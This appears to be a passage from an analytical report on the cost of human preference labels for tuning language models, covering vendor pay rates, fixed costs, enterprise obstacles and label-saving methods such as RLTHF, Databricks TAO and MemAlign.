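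Mercor's figures for hourly pay vary widely depending on which workers they cover. Its *AI Trainer Salary* gives an average of $31 an hour for AI trainers of all kinds in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's website claimed an average of $86 for the company's own experts, and found listings from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Mercor's *Expert Model Trainer*, a listing for professionals from many fields, offers $50 to $140.

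Many of these experts seem to work only a few hours at a time. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, or roughly an hour and a half of work at $86 an hour. If most of them do this as a side job, a buyer who needs a particular specialist next week may not find one at the usual rate.

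The customer also pays the vendor's share. The median advertised rate for mathematics and science roles open to US residents is $90 an hour. If contractors get 60% to 70% of the vendor's revenue, as the investment research firm Sacra estimates for Mercor, an expert paid that rate costs the customer about $129 to $150 an hour. If a comparison takes five minutes, the customer pays around $11 to $12.50 for it, which fits Lambert's upper figure. Having three experts judge every pair, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3, would raise the price to between $32 and $38 per pair.

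### What moves the price

The time a comparison takes probably matters as much as the hourly rate. Choosing between two short poems might take a minute, while checking two 20-page research reports could take an hour, which would cost over $100 at rates of $129 to $150 an hour. Search engines and tools for running code can shorten the checking, but it may still take much longer than forming a first impression.

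Preference labelling tends to get more expensive as AI improves, because the useful comparisons move to harder questions that fewer people can judge. In Interconnects, Lambert adds that demand for specialists leads vendors to hire more people in the United States and other Western countries. These contractors can leave for a better offer, so he expects much of any price rise to go to them rather than to the vendors.

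A laboratory with steady demand can hire its own annotators instead of using a vendor. It avoids the vendor's share of the price and gains more control, but has to recruit the annotators and keep them busy between training runs. Lambert mentions that Google had already started doing this.

### Costs that don't depend on the number of labels

The price per comparison leaves out much of what a buyer spends. The cost of paying labellers, the vendor's share and checking individual labels grows with the number of comparisons, but writing the instructions, building the training pipeline and setting up tests cost about the same for 10,000 comparisons as for a million. A buyer also needs staff who can train a model and work out why a batch of comparisons didn't improve it.

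Calibration falls between the two, because a buyer has to repeat it for each new task or group of labellers, whatever the size of the order. The TikTok study's researchers spent £312, of which 23% went on a test and a pilot, 25% on the platform's fee, and only 52% on the main round of labelling.

Budgets for preference data can easily miss the costs of instructions, software and staff. Liu and colleagues offer a formula that leaves them out. It multiplies the number of pairs at each stage by the price per pair and adds the results, with $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for an AI label guided by human examples and $0.01 for an automatic check. Their example also exceeds its own $50,000 budget. The team spends $25,000 on 50,000 human labels and would spend the other $25,000 on 500,000 AI labels, so the several million automatic checks would cost tens of thousands of dollars more than it has.

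Suppose that these fixed costs come to $400,000 and each comparison costs $5. Both numbers are only illustrative.

| Comparisons | Cost of labels | Fixed costs | Total per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $25.00 |
| 100,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 | $9.00 |
| 1,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $400,000 | $5.40 |

Including fixed costs, a laboratory buying a million comparisons pays about a fifth as much for each as a team buying 20,000 at the same vendor price. A large laboratory would probably have a more elaborate pipeline, but even if its fixed costs were ten times as high, each comparison would cost $9. The laboratory can also use the same pipeline for AI feedback, rubrics and verifiable rewards, and reuse what it learned from earlier contracts. A vendor may give it a better price.

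Small buyers can share some fixed costs through a vendor. Surge AI, for example, provides labelling tools along with its workforce and charges enterprise customers per task, so they don't have to build their own tools. The buyer still needs a training pipeline and people to run it. For a small model, staff are likely to cost far more than computing. *Balancing the Budget* reports fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on hardware that rented for $1.75 an hour.

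Fixed costs also limit how much a small team saves by switching to AI labels. At one cent each, 20,000 AI labels would cost $200 instead of $100,000, but the switch would cut the $500,000 total by only about a fifth. The team would save more if it could also stop managing a vendor and calibrating human labellers, but it would still have to train the model and check that the labels had improved it.

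## Whether companies can collect preference labels for their own models

A company that fine-tunes a model for its own work may struggle to get preference labels at any price. Employees with other jobs to do may be the only people who can judge the answers, and confidentiality rules may keep everyone else from seeing the data. Each task and each internal rule may need its own labels. A new base model makes comparisons of the old model's answers less useful, and a small group of users may not produce enough feedback for random mistakes to average out. Some companies do face each of these obstacles, but most seem to avoid them by not training a model at all.

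### What the makers of alternatives say

Much of the support for the second claim comes from companies that offer alternatives to hand labelling. Snorkel AI's *Scaling human preferences in AI* (2024) says that labelling made it "prohibitively expensive" to involve a company's own experts in aligning a model. *RLTHF* (2025), by Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, adds that a firm that tunes models for customers often can't see all of a customer's data, so only the customer's own experts can judge it. Databricks' *TAO*, which announced a tuning method in 2025, makes the broadest statement, that the human-labelled data needed for fine-tuning is "not available for most enterprise tasks".

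Snorkel and Databricks were promoting products that reduce the need for labels, and the Microsoft researchers were introducing a method with the same aim. All three mention the shortage only as background and don't count the companies it affects. Their accounts still deserve some weight because they deal with such companies.

Databricks' alternative is also demanding, because it needs several thousand example requests and an accurate way to score the answers. A company without labels may well have the requests, but it still has to work out what a good answer is.

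### Experts with other jobs

Brandon Cui, a Databricks researcher, told VentureBeat that collecting labels inside a company takes so long because someone has to work across departments, set up a new process, persuade experts to do the labelling and then check its quality. He said companies don't have months to spend on this just to prototype one use of AI.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) supports the point about time, and it wasn't written to sell a product. The researchers interviewed 20 teams that had put AI agents into use, and surveyed people working on 86 deployed systems. Two of the teams, one automating insurance approvals for clinicians and the other helping engineers sort software incidents, had spent months collecting and labelling data to test their agents. Training usually takes more data than testing. Matei Zaharia, one of the study's leaders,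 is also an author of the Databricks announcement, so the study isn't entirely separate from the sellers.

Hiring more experts doesn't always help, because specialists often can't stand in for one another. In *Thomson*, a technical report on a model built by the legal information company Thomson Reuters, Chen, Parker and colleagues warn that a tax specialist may not be able to judge securities work, or a cardiologist radiology work. They advise planning for this before a labelling project starts, because qualified people in any one narrow field are often scarce.

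But many of these experts already spend time judging a model's answers. Of the 31 respondents who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on people to check the outputs. In some systems, an engineer has to approve every action that the agent suggests. Recording that decision takes almost no effort. If an expert corrects a draft, the corrected version and the original form a preference pair. These records are noisier than commissioned comparisons, since a busy engineer may approve something that is merely good enough.

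### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to tune a model for twelve tasks, such as summarising contracts or answering questions about expenses. For each task, it collects 2,000 comparisons from employees whose time costs $120 an hour, and each comparison takes five minutes. The 24,000 comparisons take 2,000 hours and cost $240,000, or $10 each. Collecting three rounds a year to keep up with new models and changed rules takes 6,000 hours and costs $720,000.

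Two thousand comparisons per task is a reasonable number, because Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance when trained on fewer. A company that starts from a good public reward model may need less data.

A large company could afford the cost, but finding the hours is harder, since they amount to about three people working full time for a year. A company with 1,500 suitable experts would need four hours from each, while one with ten would need 600 hours from each, or nearly a third of a working year.

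The table shows how the annual burden changes when one or two assumptions change. It leaves out the fixed costs of running a training pipeline.

| Change to the example | Expert hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6,000 | $720,000 |
| Each comparison takes 30 minutes | 36,000 | $4,320,000 |
| Three experts judge every pair | 18,000 | $2,160,000 |
| Each comparison takes one minute | 1,200 | $144,000 |
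| An LLM judge labels the pairs and experts check a tenth of them | 600 | $72,000 |
| 300 comparisons per task, one round a year | 300 | $36,000 |
| One task, one round a year | 167 | $20,000 |

With one task and one round a year, the labelling takes one person a month. With long documents that take half an hour to compare, it would occupy 18 experts full time. The second claim, that labelling doesn't scale, is therefore true for companies with many specialised tasks and slow judgements, but not for a company that wants to fix the tone of one chatbot.

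The $120 rate may also be too low. If the experts are lawyers who could have billed clients $400 an hour, the 6,000 hours cost the firm $2.4 million in lost fees.

Whether the labels are worth buying depends on how many people do the task. Labeling each task in the example costs $60,000 a year, the price of 500 expert hours. If 50 people do the task, the labels pay for themselves once the tuned model saves each person 12 minutes a week more than the untuned model does. If only five people do it, the tuned model has to save each of them an extra two hours a week, which is hard to achieve.

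### Data that can't leave the company

In *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, Falconer (2026), who works for the data company Confluent, gives the opinion that regulated businesses such as hospitals, law firms and banks often can't send data to an outside AI service. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data.

Even so, confidentiality often doesn't prevent a company from using someone else's model. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 used closed models, which usually means sending requests to the model's developer. Teams protected the data with contracts that forbid the developer from training on it, as the team handling insurance approvals did with medical records.

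Giving the same records to a labelling vendor is harder to justify, because the vendor's contractors would have to read them. The restriction therefore mostly rules out hired labellers and leaves the work to the company's own staff. It doesn't necessarily rule out AI feedback, because a company can run an LLM judge on its own computers using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

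But AI feedback also gets harder if an outside firm does the tuning. Someone has to read the judge's mistakes to improve its instructions, and Xu and colleagues point out that this is difficult for a provider who can't see all the data, especially for the hardest cases. A company can avoid this problem by doing its own tuning if it has someone with the skills.

### New tasks, new rules and new models

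Labels for one task can be misleading for another that looks similar. Alexander Kardos-Nyheim, a senior director at Thomson Reuters, gives an example from contract review in *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026). A promise to cover the other side's losses is important and heavily negotiated in most commercial contracts, but the same kind of clause rarely matters in a confidentiality agreement. A model that learned from commercial contracts to flag the clause as urgent would waste a lawyer's time on confidentiality agreements.

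The differences between customers can be just as large. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed couldn't build a standard test for its product because each client had its own tools and local way of speaking. Such a company might also need separate preference labels for each client.

Preference labels are poorly suited to rules that change. Suppose a company's labellers preferred answers that give the correct limit for a business dinner, $50, and the company then raises the limit to $75. Training on those labels would now reinforce the wrong answer. If the company had put the limit in the model's instructions, or had the model look it up in the current policy, it would only have to change one number. Preference labels make more sense for judgements that are stable and hard to write down, such as which risks in a contract deserve a client's attention.

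A company may not need thousands of preference labels. *An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies* (2025) describes a system for analysing privacy policies whose developers fine-tuned GPT-4o on at most 120 of their 1,087 annotated examples. They had first tried putting examples in the prompt, which worked less well, and they chose fine-tuning partly because some preferences were too subtle to explain in instructions. They used SFT on a narrow task with a fixed output format, so the result doesn't show that 120 preference pairs would teach a model to write good legal advice.

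Teams told Pan and colleagues that upgrading the base model causes problems for tuned models, which then need costly retraining. Upgrades can also cause trouble for companies that don't tune. One team had to keep old models running beside new ones because its prompts and tests depended on the old models' behaviour.

Companies that tune their own models change them often. Thomson Reuters has replaced its base model many times, according to Kardos-Nyheim. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that C3 AI, which sells business software, has repeated its training over five generations. If every change required a full round of labelling, collecting comparisons by hand would be impractical for both companies.

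Chen and colleagues deliberately used pairs of answers from other models for the first stage of training, because these were cheaper, though somewhat less relevant to their own model. They then used reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, with automatic scoring.

The form of the labels also matters here. For one dataset in *Thomson*, experts corrected a model's answers, and each corrected answer was paired with the original. When the base model changes, a company could keep the corrected answers and pair them with the new model's attempts at the same questions. This works only while the corrected answers are better than the new model's, but checking that should take less time than starting again.

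### Too few people to average out mistakes

OpenAI can collect usage signals from hundreds of millions of people. Of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey, 43% had only hundreds of users, while 26% had from tens of thousands to more than a million.

Suppose 300 employees each make five requests a week for 50 weeks, and they rate 2% of the answers. The company gets 1,500 ratings a year, or 125 for each of its twelve tasks. If a quarter of the ratings are random mistakes, then by the earlier formula for close choices, each task's 125 ratings are only as informative as about 31 clean ones. That might be enough to notice that something has gone badly wrong with a task, but not enough to train on.

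Commissioned comparisons don't have this problem, because one lawyer can label 2,000 pairs. The lawyer's random mistakes will largely average out over that many pairs, but a habit such as preferring cautious wording won't.

Using several lawyers introduces disagreement instead. Kardos-Nyheim cites a test in which three legal experts marked the same answers on a ten-point scale and agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.49). Kardos-Nyheim thinks experience can make this worse, because each expert applies refined instincts that the others don't share. A model trained on all their labels learns a blend of standards that none of them holds. Thomson Reuters therefore measured agreement throughout the project and took a drop as a sign that the instructions were unclear.

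A company can decide whose judgement counts, though, which is an advantage over a laboratory that has a billion users and no one person to settle their disagreements. If the head of the legal department wants short summaries, the model can learn to write them, and a colleague who prefers long ones can be overruled.

### How many companies fine-tune

Fourteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used models without fine-tuning them. Five used SFT, and one used a model trained with reinforcement learning, for scientific discovery. Of the five SFT teams, two used it consistently, and three used it only for clients who had training data and for whom the benefit justified the cost.

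These numbers are a rough guide at best. The 20 teams weren't a random sample, since Pan and colleagues began with contacts at large technology companies. Even if they had been, the share of all teams that fine-tune could lie anywhere between about 12% and 54%. The interviews, held between April and November 2025, covered only agents, not simpler uses of language models.

Teams that didn't tune their models mentioned the effort of building a training process and repeating it after upgrades, and two said that existing models already met their needs. Labels came up less directly. Pan and colleagues note that prompting needs fewer examples than training, and the three teams that tuned selectively based that choice partly on which clients had data. A shortage of labels seems to be one obstacle among several, and free labels wouldn't have persuaded all 14 teams to start training.

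AWS's *Advanced fine-tuning techniques for multi-agent orchestration* gives a similar proportion, saying that one in four high-stakes applications needs fine-tuning or other further training. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells tools for this. The article doesn't explain the source of the figure, and elsewhere applies it to business uses in general.

The article describes a company that trained a model on its own experts' feedback. Amazon's engineering services team first used SFT to improve a model that answers engineers' design questions, then ran PPO on feedback from its experts. PPO raised an LLM judge's score from 3.9 to 4.2 out of 5, and AWS says this reduced the effort required from those experts by 80%. The improvement in score is modest, and the article doesn't show whether more SFT would have done as well. Still, it is an example of RLHF inside a company, though few have Amazon's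 resources.

Large companies may also get stuck before they collect any labels. Sacra's *Organizational Readiness Slowed Fine Tuning Adoption* attributes the delay to security reviews, data policies, vendor approval and uncertainty about who owns the project. A startup can skip most of these steps and have one engineering team do everything. This explanation is plausible, but Sacra based it largely on an interview with the head of OpenPipe, a company that sells fine-tuning, who had an interest in blaming slow sales on something other than lack of demand.

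Prompting and retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model, cost less to try than training, but they aren't always enough. C3 AI has its own way of structuring software, which public training data doesn't cover. Lorica reports that with retrieval alone, models passed 11% of the company's internal coding tests. Agents and tools raised this to around 60%, but each answer then took about two minutes. C3 AI later trained its own model. But coding tests can supply a verifiable reward, so even a company with a strong reason to train may have little need for human comparisons.

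### What Thomson Reuters needed

Thomson Reuters was better equipped for hand labelling than almost any other company. Lorica counts more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, several trillion tokens of text, and about 30 scientists and engineers working on the model. Thomson Reuters lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing between answers, according to Kardos-Nyheim. Their instructions were to choose the answer that better served a client with a particular position, in a particular jurisdiction and at a particular stage of a matter. Partner-level lawyers also worked full time for months on rubrics for the hardest research questions.

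Chen and colleagues put the total cost of development at about $40 million, including staff, computing, experts and vendors. The final training run for the larger model cost less than $450,000. If the lawyers spent 6,000 hours on comparisons at $120 an hour, the comparisons would have cost $720,000, under 2% of the total. The true figure could be several times higher, but it would still be a small part of the total. For a company building at this scale, paying the research team is a bigger barrier than paying for preference labels.

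Even with its many lawyers, Thomson Reuters generated many of its preference pairs automatically. For each document its experts had written, a language model wrote a question that the document could answer. Several models then answered the question, most without seeing the document, and a judge model with access to the document picked the better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues say the questions and their answer keys came "at no annotation cost", which is true of the new labels, but lawyers had spent decades writing the documents. A company without such an archive couldn't copy the method.

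The larger Thomson model averaged 78.5 across the benchmarks in the report, up from 73.0 for the Qwen model it started from, but its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The improvement came from a long sequence of training stages, so it doesn't measure the effect of the lawyers' comparisons alone. The project shows that a company with thousands of its own experts can collect preference labels from them.

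### Whether a tuned model stays worth its cost

A company that tunes a small model to save money will save less as the price of commercial models falls. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for a commercial model, and a tuned model does the same work for $200,000. At constant prices, the company would recover $720,000 spent on labels in about 11 months. If the commercial price instead fell steadily, halving every year, it would reach $200,000 after about two years and four months. By then the company would have saved about $690,000, slightly less than it spent on the labels.

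That calculation is too pessimistic in some cases. The company could also tune a cheaper base model, although it might then need new labels. And a cheaper general model may still lack information about C3 AI's software or one law firm's view of risk. Cheaper general models weaken the case for tuning to save money much more than the case for tuning to capture knowledge that isn't public.

Companies that tune models often do so for only part of their work. Lorica reports that the Thomson model handles 5% to 10% of the model use in CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, mainly reviewing large numbers of contracts. Commercial models and smaller ones handle the rest. A narrower job needs fewer kinds of label, so the twelve-task example seems pessimistic even for a company that is serious about training.

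Some companies still find customization worthwhile. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as its starting point after testing several models on its own code. Cisco continued training a small Llama model on cybersecurity text, and Reddit used an Amazon service to build a model for moderation. Lorica wrote about companies that train their own models, so these cases don't show how common the practice is.

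Use of open-weight models, the usual starting point for such projects, seems uneven. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reports that they are "far from the norm" in large companies, though more popular in heavily regulated industries. In August 2026, they processed 56% of the text passing through the developer platform Vercel's AI service but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Both figures measure use, and many of those users may never have trained an open-weight model.

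## Trials of fine-tuning methods that need less human labelling

Several methods are meant to let a company tune a model without thousands of hand-labelled comparisons. For example, an LLM can label most of the pairs while experts label the doubtful ones, or experts can write rules and corrections for a machine to apply. A company can also use a reward model that someone else has trained, or train its model on the suggestions that users accept. Many of the published results come from companies that sell these methods, and in two of the research papers a model produced some or all of the labels described as human.

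### Sending experts only the doubtful pairs

RLTHF, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, is for a company that has a large set of unlabelled pairs but can afford expert labels for only a few percent of them. An LLM first labels every pair, following a short description of the task and the company's criteria. The company trains a reward model on those labels and calculates for each pair

gap = score of the answer the LLM preferred − score of the other answer

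A reward model's scores can contradict the labels it was trained on because it mostly learns patterns that hold across the data and can't fit every exception. Suppose the gaps for three pairs of contract summaries are 3.2, 0.1 and −2.5. The LLM's label for the first pair fits the general pattern and is probably right. The reward model scores the two summaries in the second pair almost equally, so an expert should look at them. The label for the third pair conflicts so strongly with the rest of the data that the method reverses it without human review.

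The next training set contains the expert labels, each repeated four times, and the AI labels with large gaps. It leaves out many of the AI labels with smaller gaps. A new reward model trained on this set produces new gaps, and the experts label another batch. In a five-round test on Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% when the expert labels were repeated and doubtful AI labels were left out. Without these two steps, it rose to only 75.8% for the same amount of human labelling. Corrected labels apparently make little difference while many similar wrong ones stay in the data.

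In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues ran these rounds on a random quarter of the pairs. With human labels for 6% of the full HH-RLHF dataset, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o's labels. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the dataset raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%.

They then had the reward model label every pair and used the labels to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge, preferred the DPO-trained model to the SFT model.

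| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus "human" labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| All "human" | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

According to the paper's appendix, nobody labelled any pairs for this experiment. When the method called for a human label, Xu and colleagues took one from the public dataset, whose labels they had already altered. They had trained a reward model on all the original human labels and then reversed every label that differed from the model's choice, which was 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries. The "human" labels were therefore in effect the choices of a reward model trained on about 161,000 human labels, and RLTHF trained another reward model to imitate it.

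Xu and colleagues did this because mistaken human labels tend to be among the doubtful pairs, which the method refers to human labellers, and would mislead later rounds. But a company's own experts will make mistakes on hard pairs too. Xu and colleagues expect people to make fewer mistakes when they have fewer pairs to label, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The original HH-RLHF labels also did much worse than the altered ones. DPO on the original labels gave a win rate of 51.0%, compared with 49.2% for GPT-4o's labels. With about 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about ±1.5 points, so the original human labels weren't clearly better than AI labels.

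The dataset is also very large, so 6% of it is about 9,700 labels. That is nearly five times the 2,000 comparisons per task in the twelve-task company example, and at five minutes each they would take an expert about 800 hours. A company with 5,000 pairs can't assume that labelling 6% of them, or 300, would be enough. Xu and colleagues warn that using only an eighth of HH-RLHF, which is still about 20,000 pairs, may limit the accuracy the method can reach.

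Having people label the pairs that are difficult for a reward model still seems a good idea. Liu and colleagues did something similar with real annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2, and it helped. The RLTHF experiment is much stronger evidence for choosing pairs this way than for any estimate of how much expert time a company would save.

### Choosing prompts that have something to teach

A team can also save labels by choosing its prompts more carefully. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time someone asks whether it is an AI, comparing two of those answers teaches it very little. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find such prompts before labelling begins.

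The model writes five answers to each prompt, and an existing reward model scores them. The Bradley–Terry formula turns each pair of scores into p, the predicted chance that a judge would prefer the first answer. The prompt's preference variance is the average of (p − 0.5)² over all the pairs. A pair whose scores differ by 1, like the two goldfish poems, contributes about 0.05. A pair whose scores differ by 4 contributes 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.25, and a pair with equal scores contributes nothing.

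Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO update can't exceed a constant times the cube root of this variance, so a prompt with low variance can produce only a small update. A prompt with high variance may still not produce a useful update, since the reward model may be separating the answers by length or formatting.

In the experiments, the half of the prompts with the highest variance usually gave better results than a random half. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and prompts from UltraFeedback, the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 was 36.2 with the high-variance half and 34.9 with the random half. With prompts from Chatbot Arena, the scores were 36.2 and 33.6. Selecting prompts by variance worked even with a reward model of only 1 billion parameters.

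They then trained the same model on UltraFeedback's original pairs, using only the tenth of the prompts with the highest variance. This model's uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 score was 37.0%, while a model trained on all the pairs peaked at 36.5%. The half-point difference could easily be chance, but matching the full dataset with a tenth of the pairs is still a good result.

The UltraFeedback labels came from GPT-4, although Guo and colleagues describe these pairs as having human annotations and present the result as a way to cut the cost of human labelling. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA say this limits the dataset's quality, because GPT-4 picked the better answer only 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, a test for reward models. So the experiment shows that a tenth of a set of AI labels can be enough. The same may well be true of human labels, since the choice of prompts doesn't depend on who labels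 them, but random mistakes average out less in a small set.

Preference variance and RLTHF select nearly opposite kinds of data. Prompts with high variance have answers that differ clearly in quality, and an LLM judge can probably label many of those correctly. RLTHF sends experts the pairs that a reward model can't separate. A company could reasonably choose prompts by variance and then have its experts label only the pairs on which the AI label is in doubt.

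### Dividing a budget between examples and comparisons

A company with a fixed budget for expert time has to decide how to divide it between writing good answers for SFT and comparing answers for the preference stage. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested five divisions, from all comparisons to all written answers. The tests used Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters and budgets of up to 15,000 examples, and covered mathematics, following exact instructions, summarization and helpfulness.

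Many divisions scored close to the best one. On most tasks, between 55% and 75% of the range of possible divisions gave at least 90% of the best score. The study therefore recommends testing the five divisions on a small model, finding the range that comes within 5% or 10% of the best result, and using the midpoint of that range for the large model. In tests on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the division found this way scored within 5% of the large model's best result 94.3% of the time.

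A 5% tolerance is quite loose for this purpose, though. DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model's average score by just under 4% in relative terms, so skipping the preference stage would have counted as near-optimal by this standard.

The procedure also saves computing but not labels. Testing the two extreme divisions takes a full budget of written answers and a full budget of comparisons, so a company that followed the procedure exactly would pay for twice the labels it meant to buy. Wang, Verma and colleagues used existing public datasets and left the cost of the search out of their budget. Computing is already cheaper than labelling, and they estimate that it costs no more than $0.0003 per training example.

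The study's main analysis leaves out budgets below 5,000 examples because results there were noisy. For a company with 2,000 examples, the best guidance comes from earlier work cited in the study. That work found that written answers help more than comparisons when the budget is small.

### Rules written by experts

Before LLM judges were as capable as they are now, Snorkel AI tried to replace individual labels with rules. An expert explains what makes an answer good, and a data scientist turns each point into a labelling function, a short program that votes on an answer. For example, a lawyer might say that a useful contract summary always gives the termination date. One function could then vote for summaries with a date near the word "terminate", and another could vote against any summary longer than a page. A technique called weak supervision combines many of these unreliable votes into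 one label for each answer. Snorkel AI then trains a model on these labels to score answers.

Snorkel AI said in January 2024 that it could build such a scoring model in as little as a day, compared with weeks or months for hand labelling. It then had a language model write five answers to each of 10,000 prompts, ranked the answers with the scoring model, and used DPO to train the language model on the best and worst ones. This raised the language model's score on AlpacaEval, an earlier version of AlpacaEval 2, by 7.4 points to 85.2.

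Most of that gain didn't depend on the experts' rules. Snorkel also trained a comparison model using a public reward model from the Open Assistant project, and the comparison model scored 83.31. If both started from the same model, the public reward model accounted for about 5.5 of the 7.4 points, and Snorkel's own scoring model added 1.9. AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows general requests, so it was unlikely to show much benefit from specialist rules.

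In its announcement, Snorkel also mentions a better-known result, second place on the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, which it achieved without labelling functions. According to Snorkel AI's model card, the team scored the answers with PairRM, a public general-purpose reward model, because the benchmark tests general preferences. The trained model scored 30.22, which put it third. It reached second place, with 34.86, only when PairRM also picked the best of 16 answers to each test question. Snorkel AI acknowledges in the model card that the leaderboard's judge favoured long answers and that PairRM might share this bias.

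These results are evidence that a reward model plus DPO can improve a small model cheaply, which other work has since confirmed. They provide little evidence about whether rules can capture an expert's judgement. With labelling functions, the expert explains answers instead of comparing them, and a data scientist has to turn each explanation into code. Whatever the expert finds hard to explain gets lost. An LLM judge can now read the explanation in plain English, which removes much of the need for code, but the expert still has to explain their judgement.

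### Scoring answers with a reward model someone else trained

TAO, a tuning method that Databricks announced in 2025, requires only example requests from the customer. The model writes many answers to each request, a scoring system rates them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The extra computing happens only during training, so the tuned model costs no more to run than the original. New requests from users become data for another round of tuning.

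Databricks tested TAO with two Llama models on three tasks. FinanceBench asks questions about companies' financial filings, DB Enterprise Arena is an internal Databricks test, and BIRD-SQL, which Databricks adapted to its own SQL dialect, asks for database queries. For each task, Databricks compared TAO with SFT on between 4,800 and 8,137 examples, and reports that TAO did better every time. According to AIM Research's *Databricks Says Clean AI Data Doesn’t Exist and Acquires Fennel*, TAO raised a Llama 3.1 model's FinanceBench score from 68.4% to 82.8%, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini.

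Gains were much smaller when Databricks tried to improve one model across many kinds of work. With 175,000 requests, TAO raised the average score of Llama 3.3 70B by 2.4 percentage points and of Llama 3.1 70B by 4.0 points, but coding didn't improve. A narrow task seems to leave more room for improvement.

The SFT baseline may not have been very strong. The FinanceBench training set consisted of synthetic questions, so beating a model fine-tuned on it doesn't show that TAO would beat one fine-tuned on answers written by financial analysts. Databricks chose the tasks, built one of them and ran the comparison itself.

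TAO's scores came from DBRM, a reward model that Databricks trained for business tasks. AIM Research reports that DBRM learned from human preferences, so "without labeled data" means without labels from the customer. Databricks says it didn't train DBRM on the three test tasks, so one group's preferences apparently helped with tasks that group hadn't judged.

Sharing a reward model among customers is a sensible way to spread the cost of human labelling. If the model needs $1 million worth of comparisons and 200 customers use it, each customer's share is $5,000. Databricks hasn't published the real figures. But all 200 customers then get the same standard for a good answer. A bank that wants its model to be unusually cautious has to add its own rules to the score, and it can find out that it needs them only if someone at the bank reads the model's answers.

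### Written corrections

A written correction can contain far more information than a preference label. In an example from Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)*, a user asks how to get the week number from a date, and the assistant suggests a function that works in several database systems but not in PostgreSQL, which the user's company uses. A label would record only that this answer was worse than another. An expert instead writes that answers should work in PostgreSQL, and the assistant applies this to later database questions.

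The assistant stores each comment in a memory and looks up the relevant ones for each new question. Finding the relevant ones is difficult because a comment about PostgreSQL should affect every database question but no question about drawing charts. The system also has to select which of its parts to change. For a question about the difference between two dates, for example, it adds PostgreSQL to both its document search and the instructions for writing the answer.

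Databricks tested this on questions about its own documentation. The answers improved noticeably after four comments. After 32, their completeness had risen by 12 percentage points, and the share that met the experts' expectations had risen from 11.7% to nearly 80%. Writing 32 comments would take less than three hours at five minutes each.

The team wrote these comments from a fixed list of expectations rather than collecting them from experts at work. An LLM judge then checked whether new answers met the same expectations. The competing systems received no comments. A fairer test would have included the same 32 comments in their instructions, since any good model would probably follow many of them.

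Experts also take longer to find mistakes as the assistant improves. When 11.7% of its answers are correct, almost every answer needs a comment, but at 80% an expert has to read about five answers to find one that does. The remaining mistakes may be harder to explain, too.

Databricks' *MemAlign* uses the same idea to correct an LLM judge. In one example, a customer complains about being charged twice. The support assistant explains the second charge and gives a date for the refund, and the judge approves the reply. An expert marks it as bad because it is cold and should have begun with reassurance. MemAlign turns this comment into a general principle for the judge and keeps the reply as an example for similar cases.

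The trial compared MemAlign with programs that automatically rewrite a judge's instructions. MemAlign's judge improved on some tasks after as few as two to ten examples. When choosing between two answers, it was worse than the alternatives at first but caught up after five to ten examples. With up to 50 examples, MemAlign was better than the programs at judging whether answers were correct, and about as good on most other tasks. It took about 40 seconds and cost about $0.03, while the programs took 9 to 85 minutes and cost $1 to $5.

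Databricks also compared written comments with plain labels. Comments had a slight advantage with five examples or fewer, and the difference narrowed as the number of examples grew. The test covered only one criterion, whether an answer interpreted technical terms correctly. It suggests that explaining judgements is more useful when an expert has time for only a few examples, and that plain labels work about as well when the expert has time for many.

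Neither ALHF nor MemAlign changes the model's parameters, so they are alternatives to fine-tuning. This helps when a rule changes, because someone can delete the old comment. The memory should also transfer to a new base model better than preference pairs do. However, each MemAlign judgement takes up to a second longer.

*RLBFF* (2025) describes a way to train reward models on people's written comments. The method extracts yes-or-no principles from the comments, such as whether the information is accurate or the code is readable, and trains a reward model to predict whether an answer satisfies a given principle. With the same amount of data, these models could outperform ones trained on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. Labellers have to write comments as well as choose between answers, as NVIDIA's did for HelpSteer3.

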